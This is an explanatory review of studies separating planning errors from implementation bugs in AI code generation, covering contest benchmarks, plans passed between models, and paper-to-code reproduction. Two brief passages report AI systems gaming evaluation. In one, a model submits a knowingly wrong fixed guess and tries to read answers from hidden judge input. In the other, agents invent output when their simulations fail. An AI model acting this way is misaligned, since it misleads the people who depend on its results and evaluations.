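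One of the benchmark's easiest problems, which o3-mini failed, illustrates the difference. A character takes whole chests of coins, fullest first, until they hold at least k coins in total. The program must find the fewest coins to add to the chests so that the character ends up with exactly k. The correct method takes chests from the fullest down while their total stays at or below k, then adds the shortfall to the fullest chest. With chests of 5, 4 and 1 and k = 6, the method stops after the 5 because adding the 4 would exceed 6, so the answer is 1.

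A programmer might instead make an idea error and look for any set of chests that adds up to k. This method gives 0 because 5 and 1 make 6, but the character would take the 4 before the 1. Another programmer might have the correct method but make an implementation error, writing `<` where "at or below" requires `<=`. With two chests of 3 and k = 6, that program stops after the first chest and returns 3 instead of 0. Both programs receive the verdict "wrong answer", so someone has to read the code to tell the errors apart.

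The two labels correspond roughly to plan errors and implementation bugs, though the experts had to infer each plan from the code. Zheng and colleagues chose o3-mini partly because they found its output the most readable. They had a second expert check the topic labels on the problems, but they do not report how often two readers agreed on the cause of a failure.

The model compares well with people on most of the details. People made all the initialisation errors, such as failing to reset a counter between test cases, and all the errors in input or output format. The model's programs almost never crashed.

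Results by problem type also suggest that long programs were not the main obstacle. The best model in the study, o4-mini-high, had an overall rating of 2116 but reached 2495 on problems that need a segment tree, a data structure that takes a fair amount of code. Most models fell below 1500 on game theory, greedy methods and other topics where solutions depend on a key insight but usually take little code.

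This evidence is weaker than it looks because the standard code for segment trees appears verbatim in training data, as Zheng and colleagues point out, and reproducing a template is easier than coding an unfamiliar plan. All the models also struggled with problems that split into many cases, often because they missed edge cases. A missed edge case can be a fault in either the plan or the code.

### Programs that failed the sample inputs

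o3-mini submitted 45 more programs that compiled but failed the sample inputs than the human contestants did. This is probably because contestants can run the samples before submitting, while o3-mini could not compile or run anything.

This difference also affects the count of idea errors. If the sample exposes a flaw in a contestant's method, the contestant can rethink it before submitting. The model's program goes straight to the judge, so the error is counted. The model's surplus of sample failures is larger than its surplus of algorithm errors, so its inability to test could explain much of the second surplus. That inability also makes its low number of implementation errors more impressive, since people had the chance to remove some of theirs before submitting.

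In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues estimate how much tools help. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues tested o4-mini at medium reasoning effort without a terminal, and measured a rating of 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. They conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points. The estimate is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways.

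A terminal lets a model fix syntax errors and test its program on the sample cases. The model can also write a slow but simple solution and compare the two programs' answers on small random inputs, which can expose bugs in edge cases. But it can also use a slow solution to find patterns in small cases and discover the algorithm from them, so the gain from tools doesn't measure implementation bugs alone.

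Without tools, o4-mini-high produced what Zheng and colleagues call an "unprecedented number of compilation errors". They suggest that it may have relied on a compiler during training and so had little pressure to write flawless code the first time. Their preliminary checks suggested that most models share o3-mini's pattern of errors, but they systematically labelled only o3-mini's failures. o4-mini-high's compilation errors are a reason to be cautious about generalising from o3-mini to other models.

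### How often are correct plans miscoded?

The comparison covers only failed submissions, so it shows the mix of errors among failures, not how often a model miscodes a correct plan. The two can be very different. A difference of 25 errors in 125 submissions is 20 percentage points, so suppose that implementation errors cause 25% of the model's failures and 45% of the people's. For 100 problems, the rate of miscoding then depends heavily on how many they solve:

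| | Solved | Failed | Failed through miscoding | Correct plans miscoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 60 | 15 | 15 of 55 (27%) |
| People | 40 | 60 | 27 | 27 of 67 (40%) |
| Model | 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 of 92.5 (3%) |
| People | 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 of 94.5 (5%) |

In both halves of the table, the model miscodes a smaller share of its correct plans than the people do. This comparison is possible because the study matched the model and the people on rating. If two groups solve the same share of the same problems, the group with fewer implementation errors among its failures also miscodes a smaller share of its correct plans. Matching also makes the study's two main findings partly the same finding. A model that codes better than people of equal overall strength must be worse at something else, and most of the remaining work is finding the algorithm.

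The table assumes that every unsolved problem produces a failed submission, but people who can't find a method often submit nothing. Suppose the people who solve 40 problems submit failed programs for only 30 of the other 60, and miscoding causes 45% of those 30 failures. If they had no correct plan for the rest of the unsolved problems, they miscoded 13.5 of 53.5 correct plans, or 25%, which is slightly better than the model's 27%. So the model's advantage could disappear even if the mix of errors among failed submissions stays the same.

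Models sometimes submit programs when they have no real method, and these failures are not bugs in implementing a good plan. This was most obvious on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge and has to choose each query. Most of o3-mini's failures on these received the verdict "idleness limit exceeded", which was rare for people. In one such problem, the program must work out a hidden expression using at most 500 queries. A program by o3-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, made one query if the expression had three terms, as in the sample, and otherwise printed a fixed guess. The model described the guess as "almost certainly wrong on many hidden expressions". In another attempt, the model wrote a program that looked for the answer in extra input that is available only when contestants test one another's solutions.

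The benchmark's scores limit how often the model could have miscoded correct plans on the easier problems. It solved 77.5% of those rated 2000 or below, so even if every failure followed a correct plan, it miscoded only 22.5% of its correct plans there. It solved 16.9% of the medium problems, rated above 2000 and up to 3000, and none of the hard ones, so its miscoding rate on the medium and hard problems could be almost anything.

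If a model rarely finds the right algorithm for hard problems, few of its failures on them can be bugs in implementing a correct algorithm. An expert's plan supplies the algorithm, so more of the failures can be implementation bugs. The results here are therefore compatible with the large implementation gaps that Hadhoud and colleagues measured with expert editorials.

### Newer scores and contests

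The 2025 scores are now out of date. In June 2025, o4-mini-high led the benchmark with a rating of 2116, solving 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) lists ratings of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. A contestant rated 2116 has about a 1% chance of solving a problem that a contestant rated 2887 has a 50% chance of solving.

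More recent results for open models report pass@1 instead of ratings. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reported 83.8% for GLM-5.2, 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 66.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Scores from different studies may not be comparable because the benchmark keeps changing. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used separate sets of 166 and 167 problems from two periods of 2025.

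At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 wrote 11 of the system's accepted programs, and an experimental model solved the last problem on its ninth submission.

In July 2026, another OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300. It solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in that division a year earlier.

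A competitor in the AtCoder finals described the algorithm division's problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. The win is therefore better evidence of skill at finding algorithms than at coding them. It suggests that the weakness at insight Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 has largely disappeared, at least in the strongest systems. If models make fewer idea errors, implementation bugs will account for a larger share of their remaining failures, even if their coding gets no worse.

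Contest wins are weak evidence of how often a first program contains a bug, because the systems can try many programs per problem. At the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run, ahead of the top human's 498.27. It could run code locally, and it generated up to 1,800 programs per problem and could submit 50 of them. On the previous year's problems, the same compressed version of the model earned 52.8% of the points with one program per problem.

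Nobody seems to have repeated the medallists' line-by-line reading on a newer model's code. The closest recent analysis, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), sorts Python failures by the judge's verdict. Wrong answers made up 92.0% of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 69.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 115. Another 31 of Claude's failures were compile errors, which the study links to badly formatted output after long written reasoning, so they may have little to do with its ability to write Python.

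A wrong answer can come from a bad plan or from bad code, as the two faulty chest programs show. The study nevertheless interprets the many wrong answers as a sign that the models fail to implement the underlying mathematics or to handle edge cases. For the 19 models that Hadhoud and colleagues tested, wrong answers were the most common failure even when the plan was an expert's editorial with a correct algorithm.

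## One model plans, another codes

Few programming tasks come with an expert's editorial, so a model usually writes the plan. The same model or another one then writes the code in response to a second request. The plan is an intermediate representation between the problem and the program, and the coding step receives it as input.

### Plans by the same model

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this method in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*. They showed a model eight tasks with plans, had it write a plan for a new task, and then asked for code that followed the plan. The plans were numbered lists of short instructions such as "Check if a number is prime", with no detail about how to do the check.

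One HumanEval task is to return the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote the code without a plan, it copied the first five answers from the examples in the task and then computed ordinary Fibonacci numbers. After writing a four-step plan, it put the prime check in a separate function and used it.

On HumanEval, the model's pass@1 rose from 48.1% to 60.3% with plans. Some of that gain came from seeing examples, since examples with code but no plans gave 52.6%. On a version of HumanEval with over 100 extra tests per task, plans beat code-only examples by 2.0 percentage points instead of 7.7. With plans derived from the reference solutions, the model scored 74.4%, so it still failed about a quarter of the tasks.

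Two months later, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, proposed plans with explicit loops and branches, preceded by the types of the input and output. (A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer.) They point out that a plain list of steps can leave the nesting unclear. One of their examples, which looks for the largest sum among several lists, begins roughly like this:

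1. Set the best sum to a very low number
2. Go through the lists one by one
3. Start a running total at 0
4. Go through the elements
5. Add each one to the total
6. If the total beats the best sum, record it

Step 6 could happen once per list or once per element, depending on its indentation. For the single list [5, -4], the first reading gives the correct answer, 1, and the second gives 5 because it records the sum before the program adds -4.

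The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 60.64% on HumanEval with structured plans, 53.29% with plain steps and 55.23% with full pseudocode. Li and colleagues suggest that a structured plan lets the model settle the approach first, because the model can write a summary such as "calculate the sum" and leave the details for later.

Their coding prompt also warns the model that the plan may contain errors, and one of the plans they print does contain one. The plan is for a HumanEval task to find how deeply brackets are nested. It adds 1 to a depth at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing one, so for "(())" the depth goes 1, 2, 1, 0. The answer is 2, the largest depth, but the plan has no step for finding it.

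### Plans by a stronger model

Jiang and colleagues also tried giving one model's plans to another. Code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 34.0% of HumanEval problems without a plan, 30.1% with its own plans and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. It could evidently implement better plans than it could write. Three even smaller models solved almost no problems with or without a plan.

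Later systems use this division mainly to save money, since a plan is short and a cheap model can write the longer program. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) found that a larger model's plans helped a smaller one, such as when GPT-mini planned for Llama-3B. GPT-mini's own plans also raised its score from 73.8% to 76.2%, while the small models' own plans had mixed effects. In *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model codes first, and a stronger model writes a plan only if the program fails verification, which avoids paying for plans on easy problems.

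The most thorough test of such pairings is the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that separates planning from coding. Each planner wrote three short, numbered plans per problem. The plans had to preserve the problem's edge cases and output format, and could not contain pseudocode. The researchers kept all three, good or bad, gave them to every coder along with the problem statement, and averaged the results. They switched off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, for both planning and coding.

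The researchers used 175 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, published between January and April 2025, and 217 tasks from Code2Bench, which asks for single functions based on code that developers committed between May and September 2025. They sorted 13 models into five groups, four by size and one of advanced models, and paired every planner with every coder in its group. In 27 of the 44 pairs that combined two different models, the coder did at least as well as it did with its own plans.

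About half of the pairs would improve this way even if only the planner's quality mattered. Suppose three models rank the same way as planners for every coder. The best planner does worse with either of the other models' plans, the middle one does better with one and worse with the other, and the worst does better with both, so three of the six switches help. This describes the study's data fairly well, because the best planner in a group was the same for every coder in nine of ten comparisons. The observed share, 61%, is slightly above half, whereas it would have been below half if models were especially good at following their own plans.

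*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), which covers code for graphics processors, found that strong models' plans helped weak models more when both came from the same family. This result may come from the particular models paired, or such code may depend more than other code on habits that models in a family share.

### The same plans, different coders

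GPT-5.6-Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, was the best planner among the advanced models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 50.67% of the LiveCodeBench problems from its own plans and 72.19% from GPT-5.6-Sol's. These are some of the pass@1 results:

| Coder | No plan | Own plans | GPT-5.6-Sol's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86% | 17.14% | 26.10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57% | 24.95% | 50.10% |
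| Gemma-3-27B | 30.29% | 27.62% | 52.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43% | 31.62% | 53.52% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57% | 29.52% | 56.57% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71% | 66.86% | 66.86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71% | 50.67% | 72.19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14% | 56.57% | 72.95% |

The last column measures coding ability. All the coders worked from the same 525 plans, three for each problem, so any mistake in a plan was given to all of them. The spread from 26.10% to 72.95% must therefore come from what the coders did with the plans.

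Coding ability here includes noticing and repairing a flawed plan, or ignoring it and solving the problem from the statement, as well as avoiding slips. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve 65.14% of the problems with no plan. The two smallest models in the table, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, give a cleaner comparison because neither solves more than a quarter of the problems without a plan. Their scores are less than six points apart without a plan and 24 points apart with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. Qwen3-4B could rarely have found these solutions alone, so most of its gain must come from coding the plans. Gemma-3-4B failed on many of the same plans, probably because it introduced implementation bugs or couldn't fill in steps that the plans left open.

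Nobody checked that GPT-5.6-Sol's plans were correct, so the column does not measure an implementation gap. Gemma-3-4B fails 73.9% of the time, and some of those failures come from bad plans.

A better plan can also be harder to code. Gemma-3-4B did better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans (28.00%) than with GPT-5.6-Sol's, although every larger coder in the table did better with GPT-5.6-Sol's. The difference for Gemma-3-4B is small, but GPT-5.6-Sol's plans may use algorithms that are too hard for a model of that size to implement.

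On Code2Bench, scores with the same planner's plans varied much less, from 29.80% for Gemma-3-4B to 41.17% for GPT-5.6-Sol coding from its own plans. Without plans, the three advanced models scored within half a point of one another, at about 36% to 37%. They may be failing many of the same tasks for a reason that better plans don't address.

Training the coder further also helped. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on a million coding examples, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 34.48% to 37.33% with the same plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, so the improvement was in the coding.

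A plan can succeed with one coder and fail with another. In one problem, the program must add up the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence of a list with at most k elements. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the list and count, for each element, how many subsequences have it as their smallest or largest. For [1, 2, 3] and k = 2, 1 is the largest element in one subsequence, 2 in two and 3 in three, which contributes 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. 1 is the smallest in three, 2 in two and 3 in one, which contributes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the answer is 24. Qwen3-8B failed to turn this plan into a working program, but Ministral-3-8B succeeded, although its own plan had not led to one.

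The study recommends pairing a large planner with a small coder. In its example, Qwen3-4B solved 37.71% of problems with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 27.43% for Qwen3-32B working directly. However, Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.86% when it wrote the code itself without a plan, so having the small model write the code saves computation but considerably reduces correctness. The loss disappears with a larger coder, as Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.05% from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, more than GPT-5.6-Sol did.

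### When a plan lowers the score

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.14% of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems without a plan and 56.57% from its own plans, a loss of 15 problems. Eight of the 13 models that planned for themselves scored lower on this benchmark than they did without a plan. The exceptions were GPT-5.6-Sol and the four Qwen3 models.

As with the models' own editorials, the likely cause is an early choice of a method that may be wrong. The cost of that choice depends on what the coder does with a bad plan. If a share q of the plans are correct, the coder succeeds with a share s of those, and it rescues a share r of the wrong ones, the overall score is

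$$qs + (1-q)r$$

Suppose 60% of the plans are correct and the coding model succeeds with 90% of those. If it also solves 5% of the problems with wrong plans, it solves 56% of all the problems. To reach 65%, it would have to solve more than a quarter of the problems with wrong plans.

The rules of the experiment probably made the early choice worse. A model that coded directly could write up to 8,192 tokens, and only its last block of code counted, so it had room to work through the problem first. The planning step allowed 2,048 tokens and prohibited deliberation, discarded approaches and self-correction. Thinking mode was also off, so the planner could not try an idea and then abandon it. A planner that could reason before writing its final plan might lose much less, so the result may not apply to models used with thinking on.

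*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested how readily coders follow a bad plan. It placed a stronger model's comments at the start of a weaker model's program, as if the weaker model had written them. The comments describe the solution before any code appears, so they work as a plan. Comments from a solution that passed its tests raised the pass@1 of four small models by 17.2 points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points and did more harm than random text. The models were evidently following these comments even though the problem statement contradicted them.

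The researchers then had a model introduce one error into each correct set of comments, by changing the name of the algorithm or a key step. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems without comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. One error removed the whole benefit of the comments, but the result was still much better than in the expert's reading of 22 editorials, where no program written from an incorrect editorial passed. In that experiment the model had instructions to follow the editorial exactly, the problems were harder, and the errors were the models' own. A model that codes from a mostly correct plan, without instructions to follow it exactly, can apparently recover from an error fairly often.

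Pan and colleagues also had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B write their own plans, either in the same answer as the code or in a separate planning step. The four changes in pass@1 ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was statistically significant. Correct plans do help these models write code, so the most likely reason for the small effect is that their own plans were wrong on the problems they could not already solve.

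A plan can also cause implementation bugs. In March 2026, Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, had Qwen3-32B plan for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 78.0% to 75.6%. Miller sorted the 15 tasks that the coder had solved alone but failed with a plan:

| What went wrong | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The coder used a library function from the plan without importing it | 7 | Implementation bug |
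| The coder made a mistake in translating a sound approach | 5 | Implementation bug |
| The planner added edge cases that do not exist | 2 | Plan error |
| The planner corrected the spelling of a parameter, `delimeter`, that the tests relied on | 1 | Plan error |

The right-hand column applies the definitions used here to Miller's categories. By that count, 12 of the 15 failures were implementation bugs, and the coder had avoided all of them when it chose its own approach. The plans led it to functions and methods that it handled less reliably. (Miller also reports 14 tasks that only the plan made solvable. A net loss of one task would be 0.6 points, not 2.4, so one of these counts must be off.)

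When the larger model instead reviewed the finished code and the coder corrected it, the score was 87.8%. The coder was also given a list of permitted imports in this setup, which may explain part of the gain, since many of the programs written from plans had failed because of imports.

### Editorials passed between models

In January 2026, Hadhoud and colleagues ran a similar exchange on their contest problems. Three open models wrote programs from editorials by five stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each open model did at least as well with every stronger model's editorials as with its own, and in many pairings it did much better.

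A coder's score with its own editorials is a weak baseline here, because all three coders scored lower with them than with no editorial. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 33.7% to 27.7%. The larger coders sometimes did better with a model's editorials than with the experts', even though the experts' editorials describe correct algorithms and the models' are sometimes wrong. The models' longer explanations must therefore have been easier to code from. In some cases, a coder solved more problems from a stronger model's editorials than that model did.

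### Pseudo2CodeQA

*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman and colleagues, August 2026) bases its main comparison on ratings, whereas the experiments so far judged programs by running them. Its pipeline uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write pseudocode, then code, then tests, and then runs the tests. GPT-5 rated each solution to the benchmark's 300 tasks from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity, reasoning and adherence to the pseudocode. The pipeline averaged 4.78 overall, compared with 4.31 for the strongest baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the pipeline.

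This is weak evidence that pseudocode improves code. When GPT-5 rated a solution, it was also given the benchmark's pseudocode and reference program, which came from the same model family as the pipeline. The pipeline's pseudocode is likely to resemble the benchmark's, so the resulting programs have an advantage on adherence even if they work no better. The baseline's label, "direct", suggests that its programs were written from the problem description alone. If so, they could lose marks for departing from pseudocode that wasn't provided when they were written.

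The ratings rose by similar amounts on all six criteria, from 0.42 for correctness to 0.51 for reasoning and adherence. Relevance rose by 0.47, although the baseline programs presumably already addressed the right task. GPT-5 may have rated the programs on a general impression rather than on each criterion separately. The comparison reports no test pass rates, and human raters had given the pipeline's programs for hard tasks high marks for correctness even though the programs failed many tests.

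The benchmark was designed to compare coding from the problem alone, from the pseudocode alone, and from both, which would isolate the effect of the pseudocode. But the published results compare the whole pipeline with direct coding, so the gain could also come from the pipeline's other steps.

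## From research papers to working code

A published research paper can also serve as a plan. Its authors have usually run the algorithm successfully at least once, but they wrote for other researchers and often left out details a programmer needs. The new code may also have to fit into an existing repository (the files that make up a software project) and use its functions and data formats.

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of task. The researchers isolated 100 algorithms, each in its own function, from the released code of 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. A model received the function's name, inputs and outputs, along with the passage of the paper describing the algorithm, and had to write the function. The researchers ran each function inside the original repository on ten test cases and counted it as correct only if every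 output matched that of the reference code.

The researchers tested six models, one of them, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Without tools, the models got between 3% and 8% of the functions right. The researchers then added two agents, which are models that can use tools and act on the results. The paper agent searches the full paper and the works it cites. The code agent searches the repository and the web, runs its code and revises it. With both agents, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 39% of the functions right.

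Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can follow an algorithm's logic but struggle to implement it. As evidence that models follow the logic, they cite the models' average reasoning graph accuracy, which was 0.731 out of 1 without tools.

### How reasoning graph accuracy works

The prompt requires the model to divide its function into steps and to write a comment above each one identifying the part of the paper's description that the step implements. Each comment and the code beneath it form a node in a graph. An edge connects one node to another if the later code uses a variable that the earlier code created or last changed. Annotators built a reference graph from the original code in the same way.

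GPT-4o then compares the two sets of comments and decides which of the model's steps do the same job as each reference step. An edge in the reference graph counts as matched if both of its steps have matches and the model's graph also connects them. The score adds up the weights of everything matched:

$$S = \sum_{i \in N_m} w_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E_m} w_{ij}$$

N_m is the set of matched nodes and E_m the set of matched edges. A node's weight grows with the complexity of its code, measured by its lines, variables, function calls and arithmetic. An edge's weight is the rescaled product of its two nodes' weights.

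Suppose a reference program sorts a list of intervals, merges them in a sweep, and then measures the gaps between them. Sorting takes one line, so the three steps might have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying the weights at each end of an edge gives 0.06 for the edge from the sort to the sweep and 0.18 for the edge from the sweep to the gaps, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. A program that leaves out the sort matches nodes with a total weight of 0.9 and an edge with a weight of 0.75. If nodes and edges each count for half, it scores 0.825. That is higher than any model's average in the main experiment, yet the program can fail whenever the input intervals are out of order.

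### Does the score measure understanding?

Reasoning graph accuracy allows partial credit, but the tests are pass-or-fail, so the two scores would differ even if the models never made a coding mistake. For example, a model that missed one small step in every paper would have high reasoning graph accuracy but fail every task.

GPT-4o also sees only the comments when it matches steps. If a comment describes sorting by start but the code beneath it sorts by end, the step still matches. The high score then reflects a correct description of wrong code, as the researchers' conclusion requires. But the model writing the code has the paper's description in its prompt and can produce a matching comment by paraphrasing it, which takes little understanding.

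The graph scores are also a poor guide to which model writes correct code. With both agents, o3-mini at its highest effort had the best graph score, 0.810, but the lowest share of correct functions, 16%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.794 and got 39% right. The contrast between 0.731 and a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that implementation is the bottleneck. The way the functions failed is better evidence.

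### Fitting code into a repository

Most functions written without tools never ran properly. Xiang and colleagues call these failures syntax errors, though with the code agent most came from misusing the repository's own functions and data. The last column below divides the correct functions by those without such errors:

| Tools | Graph score | Syntax errors | Correct | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
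| None | 0.731 | 80.3% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Paper agent | 0.745 | 83.3% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Code agent | 0.780 | 29.4% | 21.0% | 30% |
| Both | 0.790 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 31% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the code agent, and nearly all of that came from getting functions to run. Once a function ran, its chance of being right barely changed. (The comparison is rough, because the functions that ran only with the agent's help may belong to harder tasks.)

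A model without access to the repository can fail because it doesn't know what the repository's functions return. Suppose a paper says to compare the embeddings of two sentences, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. The repository's `encode()` function returns each embedding inside a dictionary, under the key "vec". A model that can't open the file will probably write code that multiplies the two results directly, and Python will stop with an error. This is an implementation bug because the paper's plan is correct, but more careful coding wouldn't have prevented it.

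Xiang and colleagues measured what share of the functions and variables used by the reference code also appeared in the generated code. Of those defined in the same file, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 9% without tools and 78% with both agents. At its highest effort, o3-mini reached 29% with the agents. Over the 100 tasks, o3-mini opened repository files an average of 25 times per setting, while the other models averaged 210. The researchers call this overthinking: the model reasons about what the repository might contain instead of opening the files to check.

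### Details missing from the papers

Searching the repository can't supply a detail of the algorithm that the paper omits. The researchers compared every description with its code and listed what the paper omitted or contradicted. The omissions included thresholds, the treatment of special cases, rules for stopping early, and numerical safeguards. For example, a formula may contain the logarithm of a probability, which is minus infinity when the probability is zero. Working code often adds a tiny constant to the probability first, but papers seldom mention it.

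Three models then repeated the tasks with both agents and this list:

| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 22% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 18% | 22% |

The paper's conclusion that missing or inconsistent descriptions largely caused the failures is too strong. Giving the models the list of omissions removed about a third of DeepSeek-V3's failures but only about one in twenty of the other two models'. The failures it prevented came from an incomplete plan, so they shouldn't count as implementation bugs. DeepSeek-V3 still failed 53 tasks with the omissions filled in, and those failures are more likely to be implementation bugs.

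Even some of those may not be errors. An algorithm can have several valid implementations whose outputs differ slightly, and the tests accept only outputs that match the reference. Xiang and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, which a programmer can call from a library or write by hand. If the losses on two examples are 0.2 and 0.4, PyTorch's version returns their average, 0.3, by default. A handwritten version that adds them returns 0.6. If the paper doesn't specify which to use, both are faithful to it, but only the one that matches the reference passes.

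### Code that runs and does the wrong thing

About two-thirds of the failures with both agents were functions that ran but gave a wrong result. Results were similar on ResearchCodeBench, which has 212 tasks based on new machine-learning methods. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, reports that the benchmark's best model got 37.3% right and that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. Like a contest verdict of "wrong answer", that category doesn't separate implementation bugs from other faults.

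Crashes matter less when a model writes the whole repository itself. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents PaperCoder, a system that turns a machine-learning paper into a complete set of files. It plans the files and their dependency order, describes what each file must do, then writes them one at a time in that order. The model chooses every function name and data format, so it doesn't have to guess anybody else's.

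A plan that lists the files to be written also needs to give their order. Seo and colleagues had a model rate generated code on a five-point scale. Code written from the research paper alone scored 3.28, and adding an overall plan raised the score to 3.40. Adding a design that listed the files without their order lowered it to 3.13, and adding the order raised it to 3.60. They suggest that without the order, the coding model became confused about which file should come first.

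Debugging the repositories for five papers by hand required changing only 0.81% of the lines. Typical repairs replaced outdated library calls and corrected mismatched data types. This low figure can mislead, because a single bad line can stop a program and because the figure counts only the changes needed to make the code run. In a check of five repositories' results, four reproduced their papers' findings at least partly, and the fifth failed because of its loss function, the formula that training minimises. Many of the errors that human evaluators found were in data processing, where papers often don't specify formats or loading steps.

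### Has the gap narrowed?

There appear to be no SciReplicate-Bench scores for 2026 models, and the July 2026 version of the survey by Kong and colleagues still lists 39% and 37.3% as the best results on the two benchmarks. Evidence on 2026 models therefore has to come from newer benchmarks, which use different papers and scoring.

The clearest parallel is in physics, where *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had agents reproduce the numerical results of 30 papers from scratch. In March 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for identifying the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent fully reproduced any paper. The scores come from separate rubrics, so the 35-point gap between method and code isn't a rate of implementation bugs. Some agents also lowered their data scores by inventing output when their simulations failed.

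The individual cases are more persuasive, because the agents wrote an analysis of the method as well as the code. In a task on the ionisation of atoms by strong laser fields, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed the condition for an electron to escape, so the simulation excluded the most important cases. In a task on very short laser pulses, the agent left out `fftshift`, a function that puts frequency data in the right order, so the pulse appeared 500 femtoseconds too early and every intensity in the output window was practically zero. In a third task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) turned every value in an array of results into "not a number".

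The reversed condition is an implementation bug by any definition, since the agent had written down the right equations. Qiu and colleagues found this kind of error more often than any other failure in turning a method into code, and it often produced no error message. Other failures began before the coding, as when one agent read the symbol k in an old paper as κ, a parameter in modern software, although k stood for a different physical quantity.

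There has been clear progress in writing whole repositories. In PaperBench Code-Dev, a model grades code for 20 machine-learning papers against a detailed rubric for each paper. PaperCoder scored 45.1 out of 100 with o3-mini in 2025, and *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reached 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in August 2026. Both the model and the method changed, so the gain can't be credited to either alone, but the model evidently matters a great deal, since ReproAgent scored 39.7 with Gemini 3 Flash.

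ReproAgent keeps a list of everything the paper requires and retrieves code from related repositories. With Gemini 3 Flash, removing the list lowered the score by 14.1 points, and removing the related code lowered it by 18.1. As in SciReplicate-Bench, other people's code helped more than a closer reading of the paper.

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rubric, and its scores are much lower. It splits 30 papers into 1,491 specific claims about the implementation, such as a threshold or the order of two steps. GPT-5.5 scored the generated code on each claim from 0 to 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301. Among the claims that scored zero, 40.8% had code under a suitable name that did something else, and 16.2% had only a placeholder. Letting Claude run its code and respond to errors, through a tool called OpenHands, raised its average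 only from 0.272 to 0.277.

These scores also penalise omissions. A repository that lacks one of the paper's comparison methods loses credit even if all its code is correct, so a low average doesn't mean most of the code contains bugs.

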